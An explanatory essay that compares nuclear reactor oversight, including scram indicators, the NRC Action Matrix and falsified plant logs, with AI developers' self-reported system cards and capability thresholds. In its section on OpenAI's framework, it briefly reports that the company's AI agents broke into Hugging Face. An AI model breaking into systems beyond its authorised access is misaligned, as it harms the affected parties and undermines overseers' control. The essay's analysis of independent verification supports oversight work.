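# Why AI safety indicators lack the independent physical records that support reactor data

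## What counts as independent evidence for a safety indicator

A safety indicator is a number or rating that an organisation reports at intervals and that others use to judge how safely it runs a plant or an AI system. In nuclear power, a typical indicator is the number of unexpected reactor shutdowns over the past year. In artificial intelligence, it might be a model's score on a test of its hacking ability, which the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) publishes at launch. In both cases, the organisation being judged reports the number. Anyone relying on it needs to know what would happen if the organisation reported a better figure than the true one, and that depends largely on whether somebody else holds a record of the same facts.

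When a large reactor stops without warning, the other companies that run the grid notice the loss of electricity, but a bad result in an AI company's test of its own model may leave no record outside the company.

### How indicators steer the inspection of reactors

A regulator cannot inspect everything, and an indicator gives it a rule for where to send its inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, adopted such rules after first relying on managers' judgment. In the 1980s and 1990s, its staff graded each plant every one to two years, and a panel of senior managers decided which plants belonged on a "Watch List". According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), many people found the panel's decisions subjective and unpredictable, and regional administrators could overrule it, often in ways that did not fit the plant's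 data. Being listed usually meant a shutdown of one to two years, which the NRC estimates cost perhaps $250 million to $500 million in the money of the time, so companies would want to know in advance what would put a plant on the list.

The replacement drew on a proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, that the NRC measure plants by objective indicators with fixed thresholds. The company would deal with its own problems as long as an indicator stayed on the good side of its threshold, and the regulator would step in if it crossed. The NRC took up the idea and combined the indicators with inspections, on the principle that neither was enough without the other.

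The result, the Reactor Oversight Process, began at all US power reactors on 2 April 2000. Every quarter, each licensee (the company licensed to operate a reactor) generates its indicator data and submits them to the NRC, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. NRC inspectors, including two who work permanently at each plant, check the licensee's data, examine areas the indicators don't cover and write up findings. Indicators and findings share a colour scale that runs from green through white and yellow to red. For an indicator, green means performance in the expected range, and red means a significant reduction in the safety margin.

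The NRC then uses a table, the Action Matrix, to settle its response. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) gives the current rules:

- A plant with only green results sits in the first column and receives the baseline inspections that every plant receives.
- White results move it to the second column and bring a supplemental inspection.
- One yellow result moves it to the third, with a deeper inspection.
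- Several yellows, or a single red, move it to the fourth. There the NRC expects the licensee to explain its plans to the commissioners and to have a third party assess its safety culture.
- The fifth column is for performance that the NRC judges unacceptable.

A white finding does not move a plant out of the first column if the licensee identified it, which gives the licensee a reason to look for its own faults. Most plants stay in that column all year. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counted 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and five in the second.

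The NRC's *Performance Indicator Program* defines the indicators as "objective data regarding licensee performance", but the same manual chapter qualifies this. Licensees take part voluntarily, although the data they submit must be complete and accurate, and the NRC can take enforcement action if it is not. The indicators do not cover every aspect of a plant. The NRC and NEI write the counting rules together in a working group that meets in public, and an NRC official decides when they cannot agree. The list of indicators is also open to negotiation. NEI (2026) has proposed in a white paper that the NRC drop the count of unplanned scrams with complications as duplicative. A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor by inserting its control rods. The NRC keeps the details of its security indicators from the public so that attackers cannot use them.

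Indicators can also lead regulators to reduce oversight across the whole industry. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) set out the NRC staff's case for fewer inspections, based partly on the scram count. Since 2020, US reactors have averaged about half as many scrams a year as in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner programme. Together with other changes, some of them only proposed at the time, this would cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Those hours include the checks on the indicator data. The lower scram count therefore helped to justify shrinking the programme that verifies it, which is reasonable only if something besides the inspectors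 and the licensee's word supports the count.

### System cards and capability thresholds

AI developers have built something that looks similar. Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which are designed tests of what the model can do or tends to do, and typically sums up each one in a score, such as the share of tasks completed. It reports the scores and the safeguards it has put in place in a document called a system card. For example, OpenAI's (2026) card for its model GPT-6 Astra includes a log of later changes, among them a new appendix of 29 September about always-on agents that run on the model. The log shows readers that the card has changed, but OpenAI writes both the log and the card.

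The counterpart of the Action Matrix is a safety framework, in which the developer states beforehand what it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. The developer commits to stronger safeguards at set levels of ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

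In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded from further evaluations that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

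Much as at a reactor, control tightens when a measurement crosses a threshold, but different people are in charge of each step. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and another before public release, with the same group reviewing and the same committee overseeing. All of these checks are inside the organisation that built the model, ran the tests and stands to gain from the release.

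The developer can also change its own thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and as Astra neared the Critical threshold. A revision after a failure may well make the rules stricter. But OpenAI can change its rules without anyone else's agreement, whereas NEI, which also negotiates the rules for measuring its members, needs the NRC's agreement to change them.

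OpenAI's decision to rate its own product Critical deserves more credit than a favourable rating would, because it is an inconvenient admission that brings duties and costs. Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. But this credit rests on a guess about motives, and the same reasoning would not support a developer's report that its model has stayed below a threshold.

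### Four questions about a record

What would help is a record outside the developer's control. An *independent trace* is a record of an event that the party reporting the event did not make, or cannot alter or withhold alone. A weaker relative is the *separate internal record*: the reporting organisation holds it, but other people made it or made it for another purpose, as with the data from a plant's electronic door locks. Four questions help to sort records of either kind, in a power plant or a software company:

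1. Who made the record?
2. Who could alter or withhold it?
3. Did its maker have a purpose other than the safety report?
4. Does it show an event, a quantity, or the safety property itself?

Suppose a firm insures a delivery van at a premium that rises with mileage, and reports 20,000 miles for the year based on the driver's log. The driver works for the firm, which keeps the log mainly to support the report. Nothing about the log would prevent the firm from understating the mileage to lower its premium.

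Part of the van's regular route is a toll road, where the operator's cameras photograph the number plate at each entry and exit. The operator made these records and the firm cannot edit them, though it could prevent new ones by sending the van another way. The test has separate questions about who made a record and who controls it, because one party can make a record that another controls. The operator issues the paper toll receipt in the driver's cab, but the driver can throw it away. The driver takes the odometer photograph that he sends to the insurer on New Year's Day, but he cannot change it afterwards. The operator's database passes both parts of the test, so it deserves more weight than the receipt or the photograph.

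The third question is about motive. The operator photographs vans in order to send bills and has no stake in anybody's insurance premium. Its records may still contain errors, or even be biased, since it earns money from every passage it counts. But the drivers who pay the bills will dispute journeys they never made, and a record accepted by two parties with opposed interests is good evidence to use for another purpose.

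Each entry shows that a particular van passed a particular point at a particular time. Added up, the entries give only a minimum mileage, because the cameras do not cover the free roads. If the toll journeys come to 26,000 miles, the report of 20,000 is false. If they come to 9,000, the report could be true, but so could a report of 12,000 or 40,000, and only the driver's log covers the remaining miles. Many independent traces likewise rule out some false reports without confirming the one that the organisation made.

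The gate book at the firm's depot is more independent than the log but less independent than the toll data. The guards use it to note every van that leaves or returns, so that they know who is on site if there is a fire. The firm owns the book and could rewrite it, but it would need the guards' help, or at least their silence, and would have to make the new entries agree with everything else the guards wrote down that year. A separate internal record like this makes a lie harder to keep up, but it has almost no value if the firm's leaders are willing to involve everyone in the lie.

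### An event, a number and a safe system

Nothing so far shows whether the driver is any good. An insurer with perfect toll data knows that the van was on the road on 3 March and the minimum distance it drove that year. It can also work out the van's average speed between two cameras, which is 75 miles an hour if the van covered 50 miles in 40 minutes. But it does not know whether the brakes work or whether the driver was looking at his phone.

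Three claims are easy to confuse: that an event happened, that a reported number is accurate, and that a system is safe. An independent record can support the first two without supporting the third.

At a reactor, the first claim is that the plant scrammed on a certain day. The second is that the licensee's count for the quarter is right, which depends both on what happened each day and on the counting rules, such as what makes a shutdown "unplanned". The third is that the plant is safe, which a correct count of scrams does not establish. A reactor can run for a year without a scram while a backup pump that nobody has needed sits broken. King calls scram data "objective and generally not subject to interpretation", but adds that the trend is "not an absolute measure of performance". The NRC counts scrams because they disturb the plant and put demands on its safety systems and operators, so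 fewer scrams mean fewer occasions for something worse. This makes the count a sensible proxy for safety, but accurate records do not make it a direct measure.

For an AI evaluation, the first claim is that the developer ran the test as described, on the model it later released. The second is that the published score is the one the test produced. The third is that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability. OpenAI's statement about Astra is a claim of this third kind, since it describes what the model can do given the right tools, whether or not it has ever done it. It is more ambitious than the scram count in that it addresses the hazard directly, but less evidence supports it. Unless an outsider took part in the test or repeated it, even the first claim rests on files that the developer made, keeps and can decline to show. An outsider who saw all those files could confirm the run and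 the score, but would still have to ask whether the test was a good measure of the danger.

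## The records a reactor shutdown leaves

At 2:49 a.m. on 12 February 2026, operators at the Columbia Generating Station in Washington state rapidly shut down their reactor by hand. The reactor was at full power when both of its recirculation pumps, which push water through the core, stopped working. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Northwest’s only nuclear power plant shut down after problem detected*, the plant can run on one pump, but losing both would have triggered an automatic shutdown if the operators had not acted first.

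The licensee, Energy Northwest, reported no effect on the health of the public or the staff. An uneventful scram like this is a good test of whether physical evidence backs reactor data, because nobody outside the plant had a special reason to watch. It still left records in at least three organisations.

### From the control room to the public file

The plant's computer makes the earliest and most detailed record. It stores pump speeds, neutron levels, valve positions and alarms with the time of each, so an engineer can work out which pump failed first and how fast the control rods went in. The operators also keep a log of what they saw and did. Both records belong to the licensee. NRC inspectors can read them, but they must rely on instruments that the licensee installed and calibrates, and on files that it stores.

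The NRC has a direct link to plant computers, the Emergency Response Data System, which sends it live readings from the reactor. Under 10 CFR 50.72, a licensee must turn the link on within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. Energy Northwest reported the Columbia scram as a non-emergency, so the rule did not require it to turn the link on. The system helps NRC staff follow an accident as it develops, but it is of little use for counting ordinary scrams.

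The grid operator's record is the most independent. Columbia can generate 1,207 megawatts, and a scram from full power removes that supply almost at once. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, so the loss lowers the frequency of the current across western North America until other power stations raise their output. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs most of the region's high-voltage lines, has to replace the missing power and settle the accounts for it. Energy Northwest cannot edit the agency's meter data, which are independent in much the same way as the toll operator's database in the delivery van example.

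However, the meters show only that the electricity stopped. Columbia's previous unplanned outage, in May 2018, began when a main transformer disconnected after a grid disturbance, The Spokesman-Review reported. From outside, that would look much like a shutdown that began with a failed pump.

A reactor can also scram while generating almost no power. On 26 February 2026, two weeks after the Columbia event, operators at another plant scrammed a reactor at 1 per cent power during startup because equipment on the non-nuclear side was not responding as expected. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026) lists the reactor as critical, meaning it was sustaining a chain reaction. Such a scram counts towards the indicator like any other, but the grid operator sees no drop in output.

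The next record is the licensee's call to the NRC. Regulation 50.72 gives licensees four hours to report a scram of a critical reactor and eight hours to report that certain safety systems have started up. Energy Northwest reported under both headings, by phone and email, and the NRC published the text in its *Event Notification Report for February 17, 2026* (2026). A call can take most of the four hours. When a reactor in Georgia scrammed automatically from full power on 23 April, the licensee called three hours and 26 minutes later, according to the times in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026). The licensee for the startup scram called after two hours and 11 minutes.

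The licensee writes this notification itself and could, in principle, not send it. Once it has called, though, it cannot take the record back, and the account is soon in public use. In August, operators scrammed a Florida reactor after three control rods dropped into its core. WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026) quoted the notification at length and cited the NRC's website to report that the unit was still down.

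Each day, the NRC also publishes a list of every US reactor's power level. The plants supply the figures, so the list is no more independent in origin than the notification, but it puts a power level and a date on public record weeks before the licensee submits its indicators. People outside the NRC follow the list closely. *South Texas 2 trips offline, unscheduled outage underway* (Core Content, 2026), a post on a website for nuclear workers, reported a shutdown in June with the daily list among its sources. A follow-up was added when the NRC's notification appeared.

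The NRC's resident inspectors also make their own records. Energy Northwest told the resident at Columbia about the scram, who probably wasn't in the control room at that hour. But an inspector arriving that morning would find the control rods fully inserted in a reactor that should be at full power, and the staff busy with the repair. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) directs residents to walk through the control room, read its logs several times a week and check that the logs agree with the instruments. Residents also attend the licensee's planning meetings. Their inspection reports include a dated history of each reactor's power. In a report on the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, for example, inspectors noted that a unit dropped to 66 per cent power on 23 November 2025 for work and tests on its control rods and returned to full power the next day.

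The last record is the licensee event report, which 10 CFR 50.73 requires the licensee to file within 60 days of discovering the event. Columbia's deadline was 13 April. The report is usually the fullest public account of what failed and why. Because the licensee investigates the event and writes the report itself, the only independent check comes after filing, when the NRC has a copy and the inspectors can compare it with what they saw at the plant.

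### How one missing scram changes the indicator

The quarterly indicator data come after all of this. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) sets the deadline at the 21st of the month after the quarter ends, so Energy Northwest's figures for the quarter of the scram would have been due on 21 April, eight days after the event report. The guideline distinguishes the scram count, which licensees submit voluntarily, from the reports of individual scrams, which the law requires. To hide a scram without contradicting itself, a licensee would therefore have to break the reporting rules before it filled in the quarterly data.

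The indicator is a rate, worked out over the last four quarters:

unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

Critical hours are the hours when the reactor was sustaining a chain reaction. A reactor that is critical for 80 per cent of a year runs for about 7,000 hours, so the rate is roughly the number of scrams in a normal year of operation. Manual and automatic scrams both count, unless they are part of a planned test or shutdown. A rate of up to 3.0 is green, above 3.0 is white, above 6.0 is yellow and above 25.0 is red.

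A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or 2.6, which is green. If it scrams a fourth time and stays down for 50 hours it would otherwise have run, the rate becomes 4 × 7,000 ÷ 7,950, or 3.5, which is white and brings a supplemental inspection. The licensee then has a reason to leave one scram out of its reports. A plant with only one scram in the same period would have a rate of 0.9 and would gain nothing by hiding it.

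If the licensee reported the fourth scram as an event but left it out of the quarterly count, anyone could catch the omission by counting the event reports, without using grid data.

Hiding a scram from full power altogether would be much harder. The licensee would have to skip the call to the NRC, supply false power levels for the daily list and keep two resident inspectors from noticing an idle reactor. If it also counted the 50 hours as running time, a plant of Columbia's size would have produced about 60,000 megawatt-hours less electricity than it should have in those hours. The licensee could instead report the outage as planned, but a controlled shutdown normally takes hours, and the grid operator's meters would show the output stopping at once.

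Most of this protection disappears at low power. If the fourth scram happened at 1 per cent during startup, the grid operator would see only that the plant stayed off. The evidence would be in the control room, in the memories of the people on shift and in whatever the inspectors happened to read or hear. Intent could also be disputed, because some plants end a planned shutdown with a deliberate scram from low power, and only the licensee's procedures and logs show whether a given scram was deliberate.

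A plant could improve the figure less conspicuously by overstating its critical hours. Three scrams in 6,850 critical hours give 3.07, which rounds to 3.1 under the guideline, so the plant is rated white. With 6,900 hours the result is 3.04, which rounds to 3.0 and is rated green. An extra 50 hours would therefore change the rating, and grid data could not easily disprove them. A reactor must be critical to generate power, but it may also be critical for many hours of startup and testing without sending any out. The meters therefore establish a minimum for the critical hours but no useful maximum.

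The NRC does not appear to rely on the grid operator's record. The NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026) covers cases in which the agency has to rebuild an indicator itself because a licensee's data are missing or unreliable. For the scram rate, it suggests four sources: licensee event reports, monthly operating reports, operating logs and the NRC's own inspection reports. The licensee writes the first three. Grid data probably do more to discourage false reports than to detect them, since a licensee knows that an investigator could ask for the grid operator's record.

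### Outside support for the 17 indicators

Scrams are the best case of a reactor indicator backed by independent records. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (Inspection Procedure 71151, 2024) listed 17 indicators and what inspectors should compare each one with. The NRC retired the procedure on 1 July 2026, though inspectors still use its list for reference. The table groups the indicators by who, other than the NRC's own inspectors, might notice a false figure. The last column is a judgement based on the nature of each event, not part of the procedure.

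| Indicator | What inspectors compared it with | Who else could notice a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | Licensee event reports; record of critical hours | Grid operator, if the reactor was generating |
| Unplanned power changes | Licensee documents; record of critical hours | Grid operator |
| Unplanned scrams with complications | Licensee event reports and operating logs | Grid operator for the scram, nobody for the complication |
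| Releases of radioactive liquid or gas | Problem reports, event reports and annual release reports | Anyone sampling air or water nearby, if the release is large enough |
| Performance in emergency drills | Records of drills, exercises and real emergencies | State and local officials, where they took part |
| Safety system functional failures | Licensee event reports | Nobody |
| Availability and reliability of backup systems (five indicators) | Out-of-service hours, problem reports and engineering documents | Nobody |
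| Radioactivity of the reactor coolant | Laboratory analyses of coolant samples | Nobody |
| Coolant leak rate | Daily measurements in the operating logs | Nobody |
| Staff participation in drills | Attendance records | Nobody, for most drills |
| Readiness of emergency facilities | Records of problems and repairs | Nobody |
| Control of workers' radiation exposure | Exposure records | Nobody |
| Security equipment | Guidance in a separate security document | Nobody |

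Three indicators out of 17 have firm support from outside, two have some, and 12 have none to speak of.

Even firm physical records of an event leave open whether it should count towards an indicator. An unplanned power change counts if it exceeds 20 per cent of full power. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) describes a dispute over an event at the Hatch plant in Georgia, where power dropped quickly and settled just short of that limit. The operators then held power between about 78 and 82 per cent. They had to allow for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a power reduction, lowering power further. At 78 per cent, the drop from full power is 22 per cent, which exceeds the limit. The industry argues that the drift caused by xenon and the width of the control band should not count towards the 20 per cent. Better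 meters would not settle this, because people can agree on every power reading and still disagree about what to count.

Confirming that a power change was "unplanned" is similarly difficult. The guideline counts a change as unplanned if the licensee begins it less than 72 hours after discovering the problem that required it. Columbia stopped generating in December 2021 because of a problem with turbine balance weights. Energy Northwest treated the outage as planned because it had first agreed on a convenient time with the Bonneville Power Administration. The grid agency could confirm when they made that arrangement and when the power went off, but the record of when someone at the plant first noticed the problem is in the licensee's files.

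Complications are even harder to see from outside. Energy Northwest told the NRC that after the Columbia scram, operators reset the trip signal and then saw some equipment operating erratically in automatic mode. Whether such trouble makes a scram "complicated" depends on detailed definitions and on what the logs contain.

Most of the remaining indicators concern equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong. If an emergency diesel generator is broken for a week and nobody needs it, the plant keeps supplying power and outsiders have no reason to suspect a fault. Five of the 17 indicators measure how often such systems are out of service and how often they fail when started. Reliability is again a fraction, and the licensee supplies both numbers. A pump that fails once in 40 starts has a failure rate of 2.5 per cent, but if the licensee estimates 60 starts, the reported rate falls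 to 1.7 per cent. The NRC warned inspectors about such overestimates and told them to compare estimated starts with test results. For equipment that adds little to the plant's overall risk, inspectors needed only to check that the out-of-service hours looked reasonable. According to Benney, NEI has now proposed that the NRC drop all five indicators.

Licensees have some discretion over the count of safety system failures. A licensee can report a failure to the NRC as an event and then exclude it from the indicator based on an engineering analysis. Inspectors were to check that the analysis used valid assumptions. The exclusion is still visible, because the event report remains in the public file.

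A plant can have many physical records of a coolant leak and still have none that are independent of the licensee, because the licensee owns all the instruments. A leak inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, raises the water level in the sump, the humidity and the readings of the radiation monitors. Resident inspectors follow all of these to see whether a leak is real. A licensee that wanted to understate the leak rate would have to make the readings from several instruments agree, which is much more work than changing one number.

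Some of the better evidence comes from separate internal records. When workers leave the controlled part of a plant, the exit system logs the dose each has received. Under the procedure, inspectors pulled the records of exits above 100 millirem, a small fraction of the annual limit, and checked ten or more against the dose the job's permit allowed. A manager who left an overexposure out of the indicator would also have to deal with this log, which other staff keep to protect the workers. The same is true of the corrective action programme, in which employees report problems to get them fixed. Even so, plant staff have falsified logs.

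Only some drills leave a record outside the plant. In a real emergency or a full exercise, the plant must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes for the notification to count as a success, and the person who answers has a record of when the call came. Many smaller drills take place entirely within the plant.

### How closely the NRC checks the figures

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires these voluntary submissions to be complete and accurate, so a false figure can be a violation even though sending no figure would not be. A licensee that stopped reporting would get additional inspections in place of the missing data. While the NRC investigates figures it no longer trusts, it shows the indicator in grey on its website with a letter D, for discrepant. Under the guideline, a correction that leaves the indicator green can wait for the next quarterly report.

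Inspection Procedure 71151 allotted inspectors 19 to 23 hours a year to check all of this at a site with one reactor. At a two-reactor site it allotted 25 to 31 hours, at most about 1.5 per cent of the 2,012 hours that King gave for the baseline programme. The NRC had halved the estimate in 2016 to match the time inspectors were spending. Inspectors mostly compared the licensee's figures with the licensee's logs, problem reports and event reports. This is a good way to find arithmetical mistakes and misread rules, but it would not reveal a failure that the licensee had kept out of both the figures and the records.

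That limits what past checks can prove. King recommended retiring the procedure partly because it had produced very few violations or findings, and few of those had moved a plant to another column of the Action Matrix. Inspectors also told the NRC that the work took more time than its safety value justified. The simplest explanation for the few findings, and it may well be right, is that licensees report honestly and carefully, but comparing two sets of records from the same company would also produce few findings if the company had made them agree.

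King's figures also show that from 2015 to 2024, every indicator that left the green band involved a plant transient, a disturbance in the reactor's operation such as a scram or a sudden change of power. These are the events outsiders are best placed to notice. Over the same ten years, no indicator of backup equipment, coolant, drills or radiation exposure crossed its threshold at any US reactor. The plants may have performed well in these areas, or the thresholds may be too generous to catch much. Licensees may also have been somewhat more forgiving when judging things that nobody else can measure. The published data cannot separate these explanations.

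Since July 2026, resident inspectors have verified the reactor safety indicators when something happens at the plant that may affect them, and there is no longer a fixed annual check of every indicator. After an unplanned drop in power of more than 20 per cent, for instance, an inspector may check whether the licensee has counted it. Emergency preparedness indicators are checked every two years, and specialists in radiation and security cover their own areas. The arrangement works well for scrams and power changes, because inspectors will hear about those anyway. It works less well for a backup pump that fails a test, because the inspector has to learn of the failure before having any reason to check whether the licensee reported it.

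The claim that independent physical records support reactor data is therefore right about scrams and large power changes while a plant is generating, but it describes most of the other indicators poorly. The main outside check on those is an NRC employee who works at the plant, has a legal right to read the licensee's files and can inspect equipment such as pumps in person.

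## When reactor records were false or missing

Inspectors who compare an indicator with a plant's logs trust the people who wrote the logs. In 1992, managers at several US plants discovered that some staff had logged inspections they never made. The evidence came from the electronic door locks, which the security departments ran for other purposes.

### Rounds that nobody walked

Auxiliary operators walk set rounds through a plant, inspect the equipment and log its condition. The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992) reports that on 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's computer record of card-key entries, to check that rounds were being done properly. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against several areas, including some he had not entered.

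The licensee appointed a review team, which searched logs and security records going back to the start of full-power operation and found more discrepancies. Some broke the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in a plant's licence, and some involved licensed operators, who are qualified to run the reactor itself.

Through random checks at Millstone in Connecticut, the licensee found that several operators had not completed rounds they had logged, and it extended the check to everyone in that job. Random checks at Haddam Neck, also in Connecticut, had found no discrepancies by the time the NRC issued its notice. Oyster Creek in New Jersey was already comparing door entries with rounds at random, and it caught several operators that way. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost his job, several resigned and several others served suspensions.

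NRC inspectors then examined log-keeping across the country. *Verification of Plant Records* (1993), the NRC's letter to all licensees, reports that at about 30 sites, at least one log entry disagreed with the security computer. The NRC warned that the plants were hard to compare, because they differed in how many areas had computerised locks and how many entries the licensee had checked. Some licensees had greatly enlarged their sample after finding a first discrepancy.

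Sample size matters when a plant is counted for having at least one false log entry. Suppose that one entry in 200 is false at every plant. A licensee that checks 50 entries has a 22 per cent chance of finding a false one, and a licensee that checks 500 has a 92 per cent chance. The plants would be equally honest, but those that checked more entries would be more likely to be among the 30.

Not every discrepancy was a lie. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had walked the round. At one plant, managers found that nobody could finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to repeatedly change in and out of protective clothing. So the figure of 30 sites shows that bad entries were not confined to a few plants, but it gives little indication of how common they were at any of them.

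The accuracy rule in 10 CFR 50.9 covers logs as well as indicators. The NRC issued a notice of violation to every licensee with logging violations but fined none of them, reasoning that the licensees had found the false entries, either on their own or in checks made after the 1992 notice, and had already disciplined the people involved.

Door data exposed false logs again two decades later, at the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana. Contract workers there had to walk an hourly fire watch, which plants use when part of their normal fire protection is out of order. Opening one of the security doors on the route usually set off an alarm at the security desk. According to the Herald-Guide's *Waterford 3 contractors falsified inspection records*, a security officer noticed the alarm had not come in and asked the fire watch about it. The licensee then checked the card-reader data and found many tours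 that the workers had logged but not made.

The NRC learned of the problem in January 2014 and investigated for 15 months. It concluded that seven workers had falsified their logs, which the Herald-Guide reported went on for at least ten months. Three admitted it. Another three denied wrongdoing, but the door alarm records confirmed that they had missed inspections. Without those records, investigators would have had only the workers' denials and matching logs.

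The misconduct at Waterford went beyond the contract workers. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists a supervisor who heard about the suspicions and deliberately took no action, and a manager who gave false information about a fire-watch worker's trustworthiness. The licensee settled with the NRC in 2016 by promising changes, and again there was no fine. In 2019 the NRC cited the same plant because staff had skipped parts of their required tours many times. The licensee had found this problem itself too, so its checks were working, but the earlier case had evidently not persuaded all staff to complete their tours.

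### Why door records catch staff but not managers

The door data are a separate internal record that the security department collects to control who goes where. An auxiliary operator who skips a round cannot edit them and may not think of them as a record of his work. He could fake an entry by walking to the door and using his card, but that would require much of the walking he wanted to avoid.

The comparison also worked because the licensee wanted to know whether its records were accurate. An operator who doesn't check a pump puts his employer's plant at risk, and the NRC is more lenient with companies that find their own violations. The shift superintendent at Seabrook was looking for this kind of problem when he found it.

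Even with a willing employer, door data show only that somebody entered a room. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia failed to follow the procedure for testing part of the system that trips the reactor, then made up the data for the calibration sheet. Door records could have confirmed only that they were in the right place. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, control-room operators did not accurately log an event during a startup in November 2015, when the water level rose out of control in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The operators were at their posts throughout, so door records would not have helped. The NRC first treated this violation as wilful, but withdrew that judgement in 2021.

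Door data would do little to stop a plant's management from concealing something. The operations and security departments both answer to the plant manager, who decides whether anyone compares their records and what happens to the result. He could leave the door data unread without having to falsify them. The supervisor at Waterford was much less senior, and he was still able to ignore a warning for a time.

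The same people at a licensee who would discipline an operator for a false log may have a reason to write one themselves when an event could delay a new reactor. The company loses little by admitting a skipped round, but it loses a great deal by admitting an event like that.

### The chain reaction at Shika

In June 1999, Hokuriku Electric was about two months from starting construction of a second reactor at its Shika plant on the west coast of Japan. The first reactor was shut down for a periodic inspection. Ishikawa Prefecture's *On the Criticality Accident during the Fifth Periodic Inspection* (2007) includes the company's account of the accident, in Japanese.

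At 2:18 a.m. on 18 June, workers were preparing for a test by closing valves on the control rod drives. In this type of reactor, water pressure moves the rods, which enter the core from below. The workers had started while a valve that controlled water flow was still open, so pressure built up in the pipes and pushed three of the 89 rods partly out of the core. An alarm that should have warned of the pressure was switched off because of other work.

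The reactor became critical. Its protection system sent a scram signal, but the closed valves kept the three rods from going back in, and the tanks that should have supplied emergency pressure were empty. It took 15 minutes to reinsert the rods. White pointed out in *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up* that the lids of the reactor vessel and the containment were off at the time.

The plant manager and 13 other staff gathered in the emergency room. Not all of them realised that the reactor had been critical, but some said that it might have been, and many understood that something serious had happened. Many also knew that a report could disrupt the schedule for the second reactor. The manager decided not to tell anyone outside the company. Plant staff then told head office and two other company offices by video conference that the instruments had given a false signal.

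In keeping with that decision, a section manager told the operators on shift to leave the event out of the handover log. Someone the company never identified wrote "inspection" on the neutron monitor chart, which gave later readers an innocent explanation for the jump in the line. The plant should have kept the alarm printer's list of what went wrong and when, but the only surviving copy was one that an employee had kept privately.

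Nothing was visible from outside the plant, and because the reactor was not generating, the grid lost no power. Hokuriku Electric later reviewed its measurements of radioactive gas from before and after the event and found no sign of a release. The film badges of the six workers involved showed no sign of neutron exposure. Those records also belonged to the company, but a large release or an injured worker would probably have given people outside the plant evidence of their own.

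The Shika 1 criticality accident remained secret until March 2007. According to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007), the regulator ordered all power companies in November 2006 to search their records for past misconduct, after revelations about mishandled data on hydroelectric dams. *BWR Criticality Accidents and Japan's Nuclear Safety Culture* (Kobayashi, 2007) recounts that Hokuriku Electric sent its technical staff a questionnaire and one employee confessed. The company announced the accident on 15 March, and the government ordered the reactor to shut down that day.

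In the delivery van example, the depot's gate book was almost useless against a firm whose leaders would involve everyone in the lie. The manager at Shika needed only the other people in the emergency room to stay quiet, and the operators had been told that the signal was false. Three outside lawyers concluded that nobody had informed the company's senior management. This may be right, but it rests largely on interviews with people who had good reason to say so.

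The missing information has never been fully recovered. The neutron monitors went off their scale, leaving about eight minutes without readings, so Hokuriku Electric had to calculate the reaction's power from other data. It offered two scenarios, one in which the power reached about 2 per cent of the reactor's full power, or 32 megawatts of heat, and one in which it reached about 15 per cent, or 239 megawatts. Kobayashi considered the results no better than guesswork. In the more powerful scenario, the reactor was briefly "prompt critical", meaning that the reaction grows too fast for control rods to stop it and only the heating of the fuel holds it back. Investigators therefore cannot say for certain whether the accident reached that stage. An early report would have let them examine the plant and question the workers within days, although the gap in the neutron readings would have remained.

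After Hokuriku Electric confessed about Shika, other companies admitted that control rods had slipped at their reactors too, and Kobayashi counted ten such events in all. In 1978, five rods slipped at the third reactor of the Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused a chain reaction that lasted about seven and a half hours. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, also hid the event. The only surviving record was a handwritten sheet that an employee of Toshiba, a contractor, had kept.

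That sheet and the private printout at Shika survived because individuals kept them, perhaps without any plan to use them. Neither could have exposed the accident while its owner said nothing. Once the companies began investigating, both records helped establish what had happened.

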